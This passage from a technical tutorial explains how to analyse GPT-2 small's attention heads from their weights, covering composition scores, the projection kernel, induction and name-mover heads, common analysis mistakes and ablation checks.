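Position vectors are also harder to follow through the layers in GPT-2 small than in the two-layer model. Shortformer adds the same vector to the queries' and keys' inputs in every layer. GPT-2 adds it only once, before the first layer, so earlier components may have altered it by the time later layers read it from the residual stream. The positions-only test for previous-token heads uses the original vectors, so it is most reliable in the first layer.

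### Why can't we multiply through an MLP?

An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. It computes

$$m(x) = W_{out}\,\mathrm{GELU}\!\left(W_{in}\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b_{in}\right) + b_{out}$$

where GELU multiplies each neuron's input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, while large negative ones become almost zero.

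A head's effect on a neuron's output therefore depends on everything else the neuron receives, so no fixed number describes how much of the head's signal the neuron passes on. Suppose a head adds 2 to a neuron's input. If the other contributions sum to 2, the input rises from 2 to 4 and the output rises by 2.05. If they sum to −4, the input rises from −4 to −2 and the output falls by 0.05.

For one particular text, we could record $\Phi(z)$ for each neuron and put the values in a diagonal matrix $\Phi$. Biases and scale aside, a path from head $g$ through the MLP to the key of head $h$ would then have the product

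$$W_{QK}^h\; W_{out}\,\Phi\,W_{in}\; W_{OV}^g$$

This resembles freezing an attention pattern, but it is less useful. An attention weight multiplies a whole vector, so we can move it outside the matrix product and study the matrices for all texts at once. But the 3,072 numbers in $\Phi$ are between the matrices, so changing them changes the product.

Some parts of an MLP can still be analyzed from the weights. Elhage and colleagues give two products for the inputs to the first MLP. $W_{in}W_E$ gives how much each token excites each neuron directly, and $W_{in}W_{OV}W_E$ gives how much the token excites the neuron through a first-layer head that attends to it. $W_U W_{out}$ gives each neuron's direct effect on the logits, which is the only effect that neurons in the last MLP have. In GPT-2, these products also need the appropriate LayerNorm folding and scales.

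Across 480 prompts, Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was no more accurate in GPT-2 small without LayerNorm. The method is a fast linear estimate of what happens when an activation from one text replaces the corresponding activation in another. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for its errors, but the paper concludes that other nonlinearities probably cause them. The remaining nonlinearities are the MLPs and the attention softmax.

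### The first MLP as part of the embedding

Heads after the first layer read a stream that already includes the first MLP's output. Analysts often treat this output as an extension of the token embedding because it depends heavily on the current token. According to the TransformerLens notebook, language models often use many of their early-layer parameters to convert tokens into a more sensible internal format.

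GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so its direct path, ignoring LayerNorm, is the symmetric table $W_E^\top W_E$. This table gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", although only "Barack Obama" is common. The first MLP can break this symmetry by changing the current token's vector.

If we leave out attention and position, the first MLP is a function of a single token, so a student can run it on all 50,257 tokens and store the results as columns of a new matrix:

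$$W_E' = W_E + \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E), \qquad C' = W_U\,W_{OV}\,W_E'$$

The copying test then uses $C'$ instead of the plain OV circuit. The nonlinear step comes before the weight product, so the rest of the calculation is still linear. This approach is much harder for a function of two tokens, which would have about 2.5 billion possible inputs. The extended embedding is an approximation, because in real text the first MLP also receives positions and the outputs of 12 attention heads.

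Wang and colleagues avoid part of this approximation by taking the stream from real sentences. In their task, the heads L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 attend to the correct name and raise its logit, so they call them name movers. To test whether these heads copy names in general, they compute a copy score:

1. Run the model and take the stream vector at a name's position just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, which simulates a head that attends only to that name.
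3. Apply the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to get a logit for every token.
4. Count a success if the name is among the five highest logits.

The copy score is the share of successes in 1,000 samples. All three name movers score above 95 per cent, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the sign of the OV matrix is reversed, they score 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

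This test is easier to pass than the top-1 accuracy test that students run on the two-layer model, since it covers only names and accepts any of the top five places. It shows that the name movers copy names, but doesn't test whether they copy other tokens. It uses the name's vector from the end of the first layer, while the name movers read the stream eight or more layers later. The result applies to a normal forward pass only if the layers in between leave enough of that vector intact.

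The first MLP was also the exception when Wang and colleagues removed MLPs one at a time. The model still performed well on the task without any one of the others, but it couldn't do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first.

### What happens between two heads?

Without its MLPs, GPT-2 small would have the 23 trillion paths mentioned earlier ($13^{12} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{13}$). Only 9,649 of these pass through two heads or fewer, while 38 per cent pass through a head in every layer. These counts don't measure how much the long paths matter, but there are too many paths to check one by one, which we can do for the 169 paths of the small model. If each path could also pass through or skip an MLP in every layer, there would be about $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ routes, and those that include an MLP would no longer be separate linear terms.

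The layers between two heads can also change the signal between them. A signal from the previous-token head L4H11 passes one MLP before it reaches a head in layer 5, and three MLPs and two attention layers before it reaches a head in layer 7. Any of these layers can add output that cancels the signal or represents it in another direction.

To see what this does to a weight product, let head $g$ write to the first of two dimensions, and let a linear layer $M$ come between $g$ and the key of head $h$. The key receives $W_K^h(I + M)W_O^g$, but the usual product leaves out $M$:

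| The key of $h$ reads | What the layer in between does | $W_K^h W_O^g$ | What $h$ receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first dimension | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| the first dimension | subtracts the first dimension from itself | 1 | 0 |
| the second dimension | copies the first dimension to the second | 0 | 1 |

Going by the weights alone, we would infer a connection in the second row that doesn't exist and miss a real one in the third. Correcting for an MLP is even harder because its nonlinearity means no single matrix $M$ works for every text.

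Elhage and colleagues saw hints that trained models erase signals. Some MLP neurons write roughly the opposite of the direction they read. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, so they may subtract part of what is already in the residual stream. These neurons and heads might erase a signal only in certain contexts, which would make the connection between two heads depend on the text.

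When Wang and colleagues use path patching to measure the direct effect of one head on another, they include routes through the MLPs in between, which a weight product leaves out. They exclude only routes through other attention heads. Their results can therefore disagree with a composition score even if both calculations are correct.

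## Do the weights of GPT-2 small reveal its induction heads?

To judge a search through the weights, we need to know which heads it should find. Researchers have made two lists of GPT-2 small's induction heads by studying its behaviour, and the lists only partly overlap.

### Which heads behave like induction heads?

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from a task in which the model has to name the right one of two people. They traced a circuit of 26 heads, including three previous-token heads (L2H2, L2H9 and L4H11) and four induction heads (L5H5, L5H8, L5H9 and L6H9).

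*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* instead scored all 144 heads on text like the repeated blocks that students use. It ran 128 sequences of 100 random tokens followed by a copy, and averaged the attention each head gave to the positions its label predicts. These are the ten highest scores for each type:

| Previous-token score | | Induction score | |
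|---|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | 0.988 | L5H1 | 0.936 |
| L3H7 | 0.533 | L5H5 | 0.927 |
| L6H8 | 0.490 | L6H9 | 0.925 |
| L2H2 | 0.485 | L7H10 | 0.914 |
| L5H6 | 0.422 | L7H2 | 0.849 |
| L3H2 | 0.408 | L10H1 | 0.474 |
| L2H9 | 0.362 | L9H9 | 0.458 |
| L3H8 | 0.344 | L9H6 | 0.437 |
| L2H5 | 0.339 | L5H0 | 0.425 |
| L3H6 | 0.330 | L10H7 | 0.367 |

L5H1 has the highest induction score but isn't in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while L5H8 and L5H9 are in the circuit but don't have top-ten induction scores. A head can affect one task without attending strongly to the induction position on random text, and a strong induction head may contribute little to a particular task.

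The paper gives each head only one label. L9H6 and L9H9 were already labelled name movers, and L10H1 and L10H7 had other labels from Wang and colleagues' circuit, so the paper's final list of six induction heads consists of the top five and L5H0. A cut-off between 0.5 and 0.8 would have left five.

Neither list shows how much these heads matter to the model. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which they measure by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. They describe their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for larger models with MLPs. When they removed induction heads from small models, in-context learning fell sharply. For large models they relied mainly on timing, since induction heads form during the same short stretch of training in which in-context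 learning suddenly improves. Anything else that develops then, including in the MLPs, could also contribute.

### What does the plain composition score find?

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Each pair has a score for Q-, K- and V-composition, which makes 28,512 scores. Even with the longer list of ten previous-token heads and six induction heads, only 53 K-composition scores link a previous-token head to an induction head.

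In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested the score on three connections already established by other means. The first is the K-composition between L4H11 and the induction head L5H5. The second is V-composition, in which a duplicate-token head, L3H0, feeds the values of the inhibition heads L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. The third is Q-composition, in which these inhibition heads feed the queries of the name mover L9H9. The inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name.

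The plain score was too noisy to be useful, because heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than a random head. This fits the earlier finding that one perfectly aligned channel between two heads can score below the random baseline, because the score averages over everything the heads read and write.

### Splitting a head into channels

Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each channel separately. The singular value decomposition writes the earlier head's OV matrix as a sum of 64 matrices of rank 1:

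$$W_{OV}^g = \sum_{j} \gamma_j\, u_j v_j^\top$$

Each channel reads along $v_j$ and writes along $u_j$ with strength $\gamma_j$. If $H$ is the later head's matrix, the composition score of one channel simplifies to

$$c_j = \frac{\|H\,\gamma_j u_j v_j^\top\|_F}{\|H\|_F\,\|\gamma_j u_j v_j^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|H u_j\|}{\|H\|_F}$$

The channel's strength cancels. For the whole head, the squared score is the average of the squared channel scores, weighted by strength squared:

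$$\text{score}^2 = \frac{\sum_j \gamma_j^2\, c_j^2}{\sum_j \gamma_j^2}$$

If 63 channels score 0.036, the random baseline, and one scores 0.25, the whole head scores 0.048 when all the channels are equally strong. If the channel scoring 0.25 is only a third as strong as the others, the whole head scores 0.038, which is hard to distinguish from the baseline. Scoring the channels separately makes the 0.25 obvious in both cases.

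This worked well for two of the three connections. In L8H6, channel 2 (counting from zero) had a composition score with L9H9 five standard deviations above the average for the head's channels. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant channel each. L3H0 fed the inhibition heads through two channels, which separate repeated tokens from new ones on random text.

The researchers then checked whether the model uses these channels. Their inhibition score is L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the top-scoring channel from one inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7 to 14 per cent, although removing L7H3's had little effect. Keeping only the top-scoring channel in each inhibition head lowered the score from about 0.7 to 0.3, compared with 0.04 when they kept only the channel with the largest singular value.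 A student who keeps only the channels with the largest singular values could therefore discard the ones the model uses.

The same method gave its highest score for L9H9's queries to a channel from L8H3, a head outside Wang and colleagues' circuit, but the channel had only small effects in two tests. L8H3 appears to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After "I am reading the", it gave about 35 per cent of its attention to a suitable noun earlier in the text, such as "book", and about 5 per cent to an unsuitable one. Removing the channel changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. L9H9's attention to the token that L8H3 attended to rose from 9 to 12 per cent on average when a large multiple of the channel's output direction was added, but the results were inconsistent across texts. The connection may matter more on other kinds of text.

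Merullo and colleagues also recovered much of Wang and colleagues' circuit by looking for heads connected to one channel of L7H9. The result is promising, but they started from a channel they already knew was important and judged by eye which heads stood out.

### Why the method missed induction

No channel stood out for the pair L4H11 and L5H5. The heads may still be connected, because the method looks for narrow channels and a previous-token record probably needs many dimensions. An inhibition signal can fit in one dimension, since it can be as simple as "avoid the first name".

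In the earlier example of two heads that share 64 equally strong directions, every channel scores $1/8$, so there are no outliers even though the connection is as wide as it can be. Comparing the average channel score with the random baseline of 0.036 would reveal the connection.

Singular directions can also be arbitrary, because when two channels are equally strong, any rotation of the pair is an equally valid decomposition. Suppose the later head reads only the direction $(1, 0)$. If the channels write along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the scores are 1 and 0. If they write along the two diagonals, both scores are 0.71 and the outlier disappears, even though neither head has changed. This may be relevant to L4H11, since *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that OV matrices have more uniform singular values in the middle layers than in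 late layers.

### Do the heads share a subspace?

The projection kernel is better suited to wide connections. To compute it, we replace each head's matrix with a projection, whose nonzero singular values are all 1, then multiply the composition score of the two projections by 64 and square the result. Its maximum is 64, and the random baseline is about 5.3.

The paper draws the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each kind of composition. For K-composition, these include connections from L4H11 and L5H6 to induction heads. The composition score also finds connections of this type, but fewer. For Q-composition, the kernel finds known connections from the inhibition head L8H10 to the name mover L9H6 and to two backup name movers, which take over when the main ones fail. None of these is in the composition score's top 20.

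To compare the measures more systematically, the paper uses a list of 36 heads with known roles, mostly from Wang and colleagues' circuit. The first test counts how many of the 60 pairs consist of two heads on the list. The second computes precision and recall at each point in the K-composition ranking, where precision is the share of heads so far that are on the list and recall is the share of the list found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of all heads are on the list.

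| Measure | Pairs with both heads on the list, of 60 | Head detection for K-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 18 | 0.451 |
| Composition score | 3 | 0.352 |
| Simplified composition score | 5 | 0.359 |
| Linear CKA | 22 | 0.323 |
| Procrustes similarity | 19 | 0.269 |

Among 60 pairs of heads chosen at random, about four would have both heads on the list, so the composition score does no better than chance on the first test. After TransformerLens preprocesses the weights, the kernel finds 17 such pairs and the composition score finds none.

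The simplified score applies the usual formula to the same two matrices as the kernel, such as $W_O^g$ and $W_K^h$, but keeps their singular values, which measure how strong each direction is. It finds only five pairs, so the kernel's advantage comes mainly from dropping the singular values rather than from leaving out the other two matrices.

However, a measure can score well on the first test by picking pairs from the right layers, because the test doesn't check whether the two heads in a pair are connected. The general measures of matrix similarity in the last two rows do better than the kernel on this test, but their top pairs are concentrated in the late layers, where many of the listed heads are, and they miss connections from early heads such as the previous-token heads.

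Across all 9,504 pairs, the rank correlation between the kernel and the composition score is 0.84 to 0.89, depending on the kind of composition. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent by either measure, it falls to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this drop is an artefact of the selection, because any selected pair that scores low on one measure must score high on the other. Even so, a student who examines only the top of each ranking will see largely different heads.

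### Induction heads read similar keys

The most direct evidence that the weights reveal induction heads comes from comparing heads with each other, without examining the earlier components that feed them. If several induction heads use the same previous-token information, their key matrices should read from similar subspaces of the residual stream.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* ranks all 10,296 pairs of heads by how much their key subspaces overlap. Only 15 of these pairs consist of two induction heads. If those pairs filled the first 15 places, the area under the precision-recall curve would be 1, while a random order would give about 0.0015. The table shows the results for both measures:

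| Pairs of the same type | Compared matrices | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | keys | 0.685 | 0.066 |
| Induction heads | queries | 0.199 | 0.023 |
| Previous-token heads | keys | 0.010 | 0.111 |
| Previous-token heads | queries | 0.012 | 0.052 |

The kernel's 0.685 means pairs of induction heads are concentrated near the top. Similarity between heads in the same layer can't fully explain this, because 11 of the 15 pairs span two layers. A student who has found one induction head by its attention pattern could therefore look for others by their keys. The student could find a group of similar heads from the weights alone, but would still need to run one of them to learn what the group does.

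The composition score does better for previous-token heads. This may be because finding the previous position takes only a few strong directions, which the score gives extra weight, while matching tokens takes many.

### A misleading source

The kernel also gives high scores to L4H7, a head that can't supply the previous token by itself. The paper ranks heads by how often, and how strongly, they are the best match for later heads' keys, and L4H7 comes first, ahead of the previous-token head L4H11. L4H7 is an identity head, which attends largely to its own position. On the repeated random text, it gave an average of 36 per cent of its attention to the current token.

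L4H7 may pass on information that earlier heads brought to that position, or transform the current token in a useful way. It could also have little effect, since later layers can read the same information directly from the residual stream. The paper doesn't establish which of these is true. Like the composition score, the kernel doesn't depend on where the earlier head attends, so it can't show that L4H11 attends one token back and L4H7 doesn't. The positions-only test could show this, but it is less reliable in layer 4 than in the first layer.

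The random baseline doesn't settle which high scores matter either, because trained heads tend to use some of the same directions whether or not they work together. For random subspaces, the kernel has a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so a score of 6 would look highly significant by that standard. Scores in GPT-2 small vary more than this even between an earlier head's values and a later head's outputs, the kind of pairing that comes closest to the random distribution. The paper warns against treating the random distribution as a null hypothesis for comparing types of pairing.

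### What does one forward pass add?

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses the weights together with the activations from one run on a particular text. The method fixes the attention patterns and the MLP neurons' activations at their values from that run. It can then trace a head's output backwards and divide the credit among all earlier components, counting contributions through the queries, keys and values separately.

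They applied it to 100 prompts from Wang and colleagues' task, starting from the four induction heads in that circuit at the second mention of the repeated name. For each input, they ranked the heads in earlier layers by credit, leaving out layer 0. The table gives the median rank of the best-placed head of each type, and how often any head of that type appeared:

| Input to the induction heads | Previous-token heads | Duplicate-token heads |
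|---|---|---|
| Keys | 3 (98%) | 8 (10%) |
| Queries | 10 (36%) | 1 (100%) |
| Values | 9 (88%) | 11 (32%) |

The first row agrees with the previous-token algorithm. The best of the three heads ranks 3rd among 48 candidates, which is better than the median rank of about 10 expected for the best of three randomly placed heads. Including layer-0 heads raises the number of candidates to 60, and the rank drops to 7th.

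A comparison with control prompts, in which no name repeats, suggests why layer 0 complicates the ranking. L4H11's share of the total credit fell from 2.9 per cent on the original prompts to 0.5 per cent on the controls, while L0H1's fell only from 13.1 to 10.3 per cent. L0H1 is labelled a duplicate-token head, but most of its contribution remains when no name repeats. Chen and colleagues suggest that such layer-0 components act like a bias. A high rank on one set of prompts therefore doesn't show that a head is part of the mechanism for that task.

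The second row of the table bears on whether GPT-2 also uses pointer arithmetic. For the induction heads' queries, a duplicate-token head appeared in every ranking, and the best-placed one had a median rank of 1. Pointer arithmetic requires this connection. L3H0's share of the credit fell from 5.6 to 0.5 per cent on the controls, an even larger drop than L4H11's. However, L3H0 copies from an earlier mention of the same name, so it may be passing on the name's identity rather than its position, and the credit doesn't distinguish between the two.

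The method follows the model's computation on each text, so its rankings reflect attention patterns and LayerNorm scales that weight products leave out. But a head can contribute a lot to a key even if the model would do equally well without it, so credit doesn't measure causal effect. The researchers also started from known induction heads, so they were using the rankings to test a proposed circuit rather than to discover one.

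They tested a simpler version of their scores against ablations in five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For attention, the simpler version measures how much an earlier component's contribution to the attention score varies across sources, as in the ranking of the two-layer model's 196 terms. They removed the component from the input to all later attention layers and recorded the change in the model's predictions. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between the simpler score and this change was 0.72 to 0.86. This is encouraging, but they tested only five components per layer and chose them to cover a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

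### Is the head the right unit?

All these rankings treat a head as one object, but some heads seem to have several functions. The name movers L9H6 and L9H9 have induction scores above 0.4, and the negative name mover L10H7 scores 0.37. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* cites Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), who split heads and MLPs into singular directions and found several functions within the same component. The inhibition heads also suggest that a head can have several functions, since one of a head's 64 channels can carry most of a signal.

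Singular directions are also limited because they must be perpendicular to each other. If a head uses two directions 45 degrees apart for different purposes, at least one channel of its singular value decomposition will mix those purposes.

A mechanism can also be spread over several heads. Nine of the ten previous-token heads in the table above give only a third to a half of their attention to the previous token. An induction head's key receives the sum of their outputs, so connections that look weak when measured one pair at a time could add up. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* divides the weights of a different language model into components that can span several heads. A search based on such components could find a shared mechanism that a ranking of pairs would miss.

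Anthropic's QK attributions, published in July 2025, use features instead. These are directions in the residual stream, learned from a model's activations, that often have a recognizable meaning. If the stream at the destination is a sum of features $d_f$ with activations $a_f$, and the stream at the source is a sum of features $e_g$ with activations $b_g$, the QK part of the score is

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g\,\left(d_f^\top W_{QK}\, e_g\right)$$

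plus an error term for whatever the features leave out. In an induction head, one large term might pair "the current token is Mary" at the destination with "the previous token was Mary" at the source. This would identify the match directly, even if ten heads and several MLPs had helped to write the second feature. But the feature wouldn't show which of them did so, and finding features requires training on a large number of activations. The analyst then has to interpret those features as well as the weights.

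### A smaller circuit for the same task

A mechanism that works in a small model may also be the wrong one to look for in GPT-2. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trained small models on a symbolic version of Wang and colleagues' task. A one-layer model with two heads and no MLPs or LayerNorm solved it perfectly. With only one layer, neither head can read the other's output, so the heads can't compose to form the kind of induction circuit described here.

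A hand-built example shows how two heads can be enough. Suppose the text names Mary and John, then mentions John again. One head divides its attention equally between the first two names and raises their logits with a strength of 2. The other attends equally to all three mentions and lowers the logits of the names there with a strength of 1:

| Name | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
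| Mary | +1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| John | +1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| Any other name | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mary gets the higher score because John appears twice, so the second head lowers John's score more. The heads in the trained model also had additive and contrastive roles, though not necessarily with these weights. In the paper, a two-layer model with one head per layer performed about as well by passing information from the first head to the second.

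GPT-2 small learned to predict ordinary text, where induction and copying are useful in many other situations. Wang and colleagues found that it reuses induction and copying heads for this task. A student who used the two-head solution as a template would miss the duplicate-token, induction and inhibition heads that come before the name movers.

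## Which mistakes do students make with weights, and what catches them?

Looking for the wrong circuit is a mistake of interpretation, but most documented mistakes are smaller, such as a wrong index or an unexpected start token. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, which reproduces the library's code for storing activations, warns that keeping track of indexes and dimensions is the "biggest footgun and source of bugs".

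Teaching material contains these mistakes too. The text of TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* describes ablating head 7 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, but the code ablates head 8. The ablation raises the loss on one sentence from 4.00 to 5.45, and a reader who trusts the text will attribute the increase to the wrong head. A learner's notes, *Induction circuits*, name heads 4 and 7 as the two-layer model's induction heads but name heads 4 and 10 a few lines later. Demidov and Goswami's description of the induction score, quoted earlier, is off by two cells.

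*Induction circuits* also makes a more serious mistake when it concludes from attention patterns alone that L0H7's OV circuit writes the previous token and that the induction heads use K-composition. Both claims are plausible for this model, but an attention pattern shows only where a head attended. Beginners find the difference between the QK and OV circuits hard, and *Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* acknowledges its author's past confusion about it.

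These records don't show how common any mistake is. In the table, "documented" means that someone published the mistake or a correction of it, and "warning" means that a library's documentation contains a warning about it. "Mathematics" means that the mistake is possible given the formulas, so those rows are not based on observations of students.

| Mistake | Basis | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
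| Wrong head or position index | documented | effect credited to a neighbouring head or token | print the index, and test a short text with a known answer |
| Weight claims based on attention patterns | documented | no weight product behind the claim | run the matching and copying tests |
| Reversed product inside a norm | documented (2021 figure) | some connections vanish | compare with the full product |
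| Transposed QK matrix | mathematics | Q- and K-composition swap, with no error message | build a pair of heads with a known connection |
| Raw weights where the analysis needs folded ones | warning | scores change with the loader | inspect the unembedding bias |
| Token table on GPT-2's bare embedding | mathematics, though the calculation is in a published notebook | known copying heads seem not to copy | use the head's real input |
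| One head tested where several share the job | mathematics | no single removal matters | remove groups, then leave one head in |
| Largest of thousands of scores read as a finding | mathematics | the top pair has no other evidence behind it | compare with the largest random score and with unrelated pairs |
| High score read as proof of use | mathematics | removing the connection changes nothing | edit one input of the later head |

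### Testing code on small matrices

The quickest way to check matrix code is to run it on matrices small enough to multiply out in full. The demo notebook multiplies a random 5 × 2 matrix by a random 2 × 5 matrix and computes the Frobenius norm of the product in two ways, from the full product and from the factors. Both give 9.9105.

The product's non-zero singular values are 8.31 and 5.40, and its non-zero eigenvalues are −6.29 and 2.31. The square root of the sum of squares is 9.91 for the singular values but 6.70 for the eigenvalues, so this example would expose code that computes a norm from eigenvalues. It would almost certainly also expose the reversed product behind the 2021 figure. The test matrices should be random because a symmetric example can hide both errors.

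Comparing norms, eigenvalues or singular values can't catch a transposed QK matrix, because a matrix and its transpose share all three. The TransformerLens documentation makes this mistake easy because one description mixes two conventions. It writes the score with $W_Q^\top W_K$, as in the column convention, but gives the function's returned factors as $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, as in the row convention.

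A pair of hand-built heads catches the swap. Take a residual stream of two numbers and heads with one dimension each. The earlier head $g$ copies the first number into the second. The later head $h$ reads the first number for its query and the second for its key, so the heads are connected by K-composition only. In the row convention of the code:

$$W_{OV}^g = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^h = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

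$$\text{K: } W_{OV}^g W_{QK}^{h\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Q: } W_{OV}^g W_{QK}^h = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The K-composition score should be 1 and the Q-composition score 0. Code with the transpose in the wrong place gives 0 and 1.

### Which weights did the library load?

An old course notebook runs without error on the raw weights from TransformerLens' newer loader, but students can tell which weights it is using from the unembedding bias. GPT-2 has no such bias, but folding the final LayerNorm creates one. In the TransformerLens notebook, it ranges from 7.03 for the comma to −3.84 for some very rare tokens. If the bias is missing or zero everywhere, the final LayerNorm has not been folded. Students can check the centring by averaging the 768 entries in each row of a head's $W_O$, in the row convention. Every average should be zero.

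Students can also load both versions of the weights and compare their next-token probabilities on one text, which should agree up to rounding error. If they do, the processing was correct, and any difference in composition scores comes from the choice of weights. Anyone publishing composition scores should therefore say which version they used.

### Giving a token table the right input

The demo notebook also computes the eigenvalue measure of copying for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in two ways. One uses the OV matrix alone, and the other multiplies it by the bare embedding and the unembedding to get a map from tokens to tokens. The results correlate strongly, but a few heads are far from the trend. Neel Nanda, who wrote the notebook, says he doesn't know how to interpret these outliers.

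The bare embedding, which leaves out the first MLP's output, could mislead students here. If the first MLP writes each token's identity into dimensions that the embedding leaves empty, and a later head copies from those dimensions, the head's table on the bare embedding would be all zeros even though the head copies every token. The table can also show copying that doesn't happen in the full model, if an earlier layer has erased the part of the embedding that the head seems to copy.

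Students can run the copying test on three inputs: the bare embedding, the embedding plus the first MLP's output, and residual stream vectors recorded from real text just before the head. If all three give the same result, the choice of input doesn't matter for that head. If only the recorded vectors show copying, the head depends on something written by layers between the first MLP and the head. GPT-2's name movers are a useful control, since Wang and colleagues showed that they copy names. A method that finds no name copying in them is probably using the wrong input.

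### The largest of 28,512 scores

The top score in a ranking can be due to chance. GPT-2 small has 28,512 composition scores, and how high the largest would be by chance depends on the heads' singular values. If one channel dominated every head and the scores were independent, we would expect the largest random score to be about 0.15. This is higher than 0.125, the score of two heads that share all 64 of their equally strong directions. If every head had 64 equally strong channels instead, the largest random score would be about 0.038.

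Real heads are somewhere in between, so students should measure how high the top score gets by chance. They can give every head a random orientation, recompute all the scores and record the largest. After 100 repetitions, they can see how often chance produces a top score at least as high as the real one. Comparing the top pair with the average random pair is too lenient, because the student chose the top pair for its high score.

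Since trained heads share some directions anyway, a comparison with unrelated trained heads is just as important. Suppose two heads in layer 4 have these K-composition scores:

| Earlier head | Score with L5H5 | Average score with the other heads in layer 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Head A has the higher score with L5H5, but it scores almost as high with every other head in layer 5, so Head B is the better candidate for a connection specific to L5H5. Students should also compare L5H5's scores across earlier heads, since some heads score high with nearly every head before them.

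A second training run is the nearest equivalent to fresh data. TransformerLens offers replications of GPT-2 small trained from five random seeds. Head numbers don't correspond across runs, so students first have to find the previous-token and induction heads again from their attention patterns. They can then test whether the same type of connection stands out.

### Predicting before measuring

Before computing any scores for the two-layer model, a student could write down a prediction to test, such as that L0H7 will have the highest K-composition score with L1H4 of the 12 first-layer heads. If the order were random, this would be right one time in 12. Predicting that L0H7 will also rank first with L1H10 would make both predictions right about once in 144 tries, if the two rankings were independent. Searching all 432 connections for the highest score isn't a test in this sense, because some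 pair is certain to come first.

The prediction should also include the kind of composition, the sign of the product's eigenvalues, and a result that would count against the hypothesis. "The heads will compose" is too vague to be proven wrong. The hand-built circuits from the Transformer Circuits Thread exercises are good practice because the student can work out in advance what removing one connection should do.

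### Removing one input

A composition score describes only what could pass between two heads. L8H3's top-scoring channel, for example, had only weak effects on L9H9. The online notes *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* set a higher standard for claims about mechanisms. An analyst should know what a head wrote, whether later components read it, and whether changing it changes the behaviour. Ablating the whole earlier head doesn't show whether later components read its output, because removing L0H7 everywhere changes the queries, keys and values of all 12 second-layer heads, as well as L0H7's direct effect on the logits.

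A more precise test removes $g$'s contribution from only one input of $h$. Let $u_j^g$ be what $g$ wrote at position $j$, and $\bar u_j^g$ its average at that position over many other random texts. The edited key is

$$k_j' = k_j - \tilde W_K^h\,\frac{u_j^g - \bar u_j^g}{\sigma_j}$$

with everything else unchanged. For the other two tests, replace the key and $\tilde W_K^h$ with the query and $\tilde W_Q^h$, or with the value and $\tilde W_V^h$. In the two-layer course model, which has no LayerNorm, $\sigma_j = 1$ and the weights need no folding. The average keeps whatever $g$ writes regardless of the text, including most of its position signal, and removes the identity of the particular token.

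In GPT-2 small, students should first keep $\sigma_j$ at its value from the intact run. They can then recompute it in a second version to see whether $g$ also matters through the length of the stream vector. For that version, they need to edit the stream entering $h$'s keys before LayerNorm.

In GPT-2, the formula removes only what $h$ reads directly from $g$ and leaves any routes through the layers in between. To remove those routes as well, students can run the model with $g$'s output replaced by its average, save the keys of $h$, and insert them into an otherwise intact run. Comparing this total edit with the direct one is informative:

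- If only the total edit matters, the signal reaches $h$ through other components.
- If only the direct edit matters, the layers in between probably cancel the signal. Removing the direct part leaves their cancelling output behind, which disturbs a key that $g$ did not affect overall.

In the two-layer model, nothing lies between the heads, so both edits give the same result.

Start tokens and leftover hooks can spoil these runs. TransformerLens adds a start token when it converts a string into tokens, which shifts every position by one. The token also changes the model's output. In the notebook's example of Wang and colleagues' task, the correct name's lead over the wrong one is 6.75 with the start token and 2.78 without it. A hook that crashes can stay in the model and alter every later run. Measuring the intact model's loss before and after each experiment catches a leftover hook, since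 the two values should match.

### One exercise on two models

The exercise tests the connection from L0H7 to L1H4 in the two-layer model, and from L4H11 to L5H5 in GPT-2 small. Each text is a start token followed by a block of 50 random tokens that appears twice. The library doesn't add a start token to an array of tokens, so the student has to include it.

1. Write down which of the three edits should matter and by how much.
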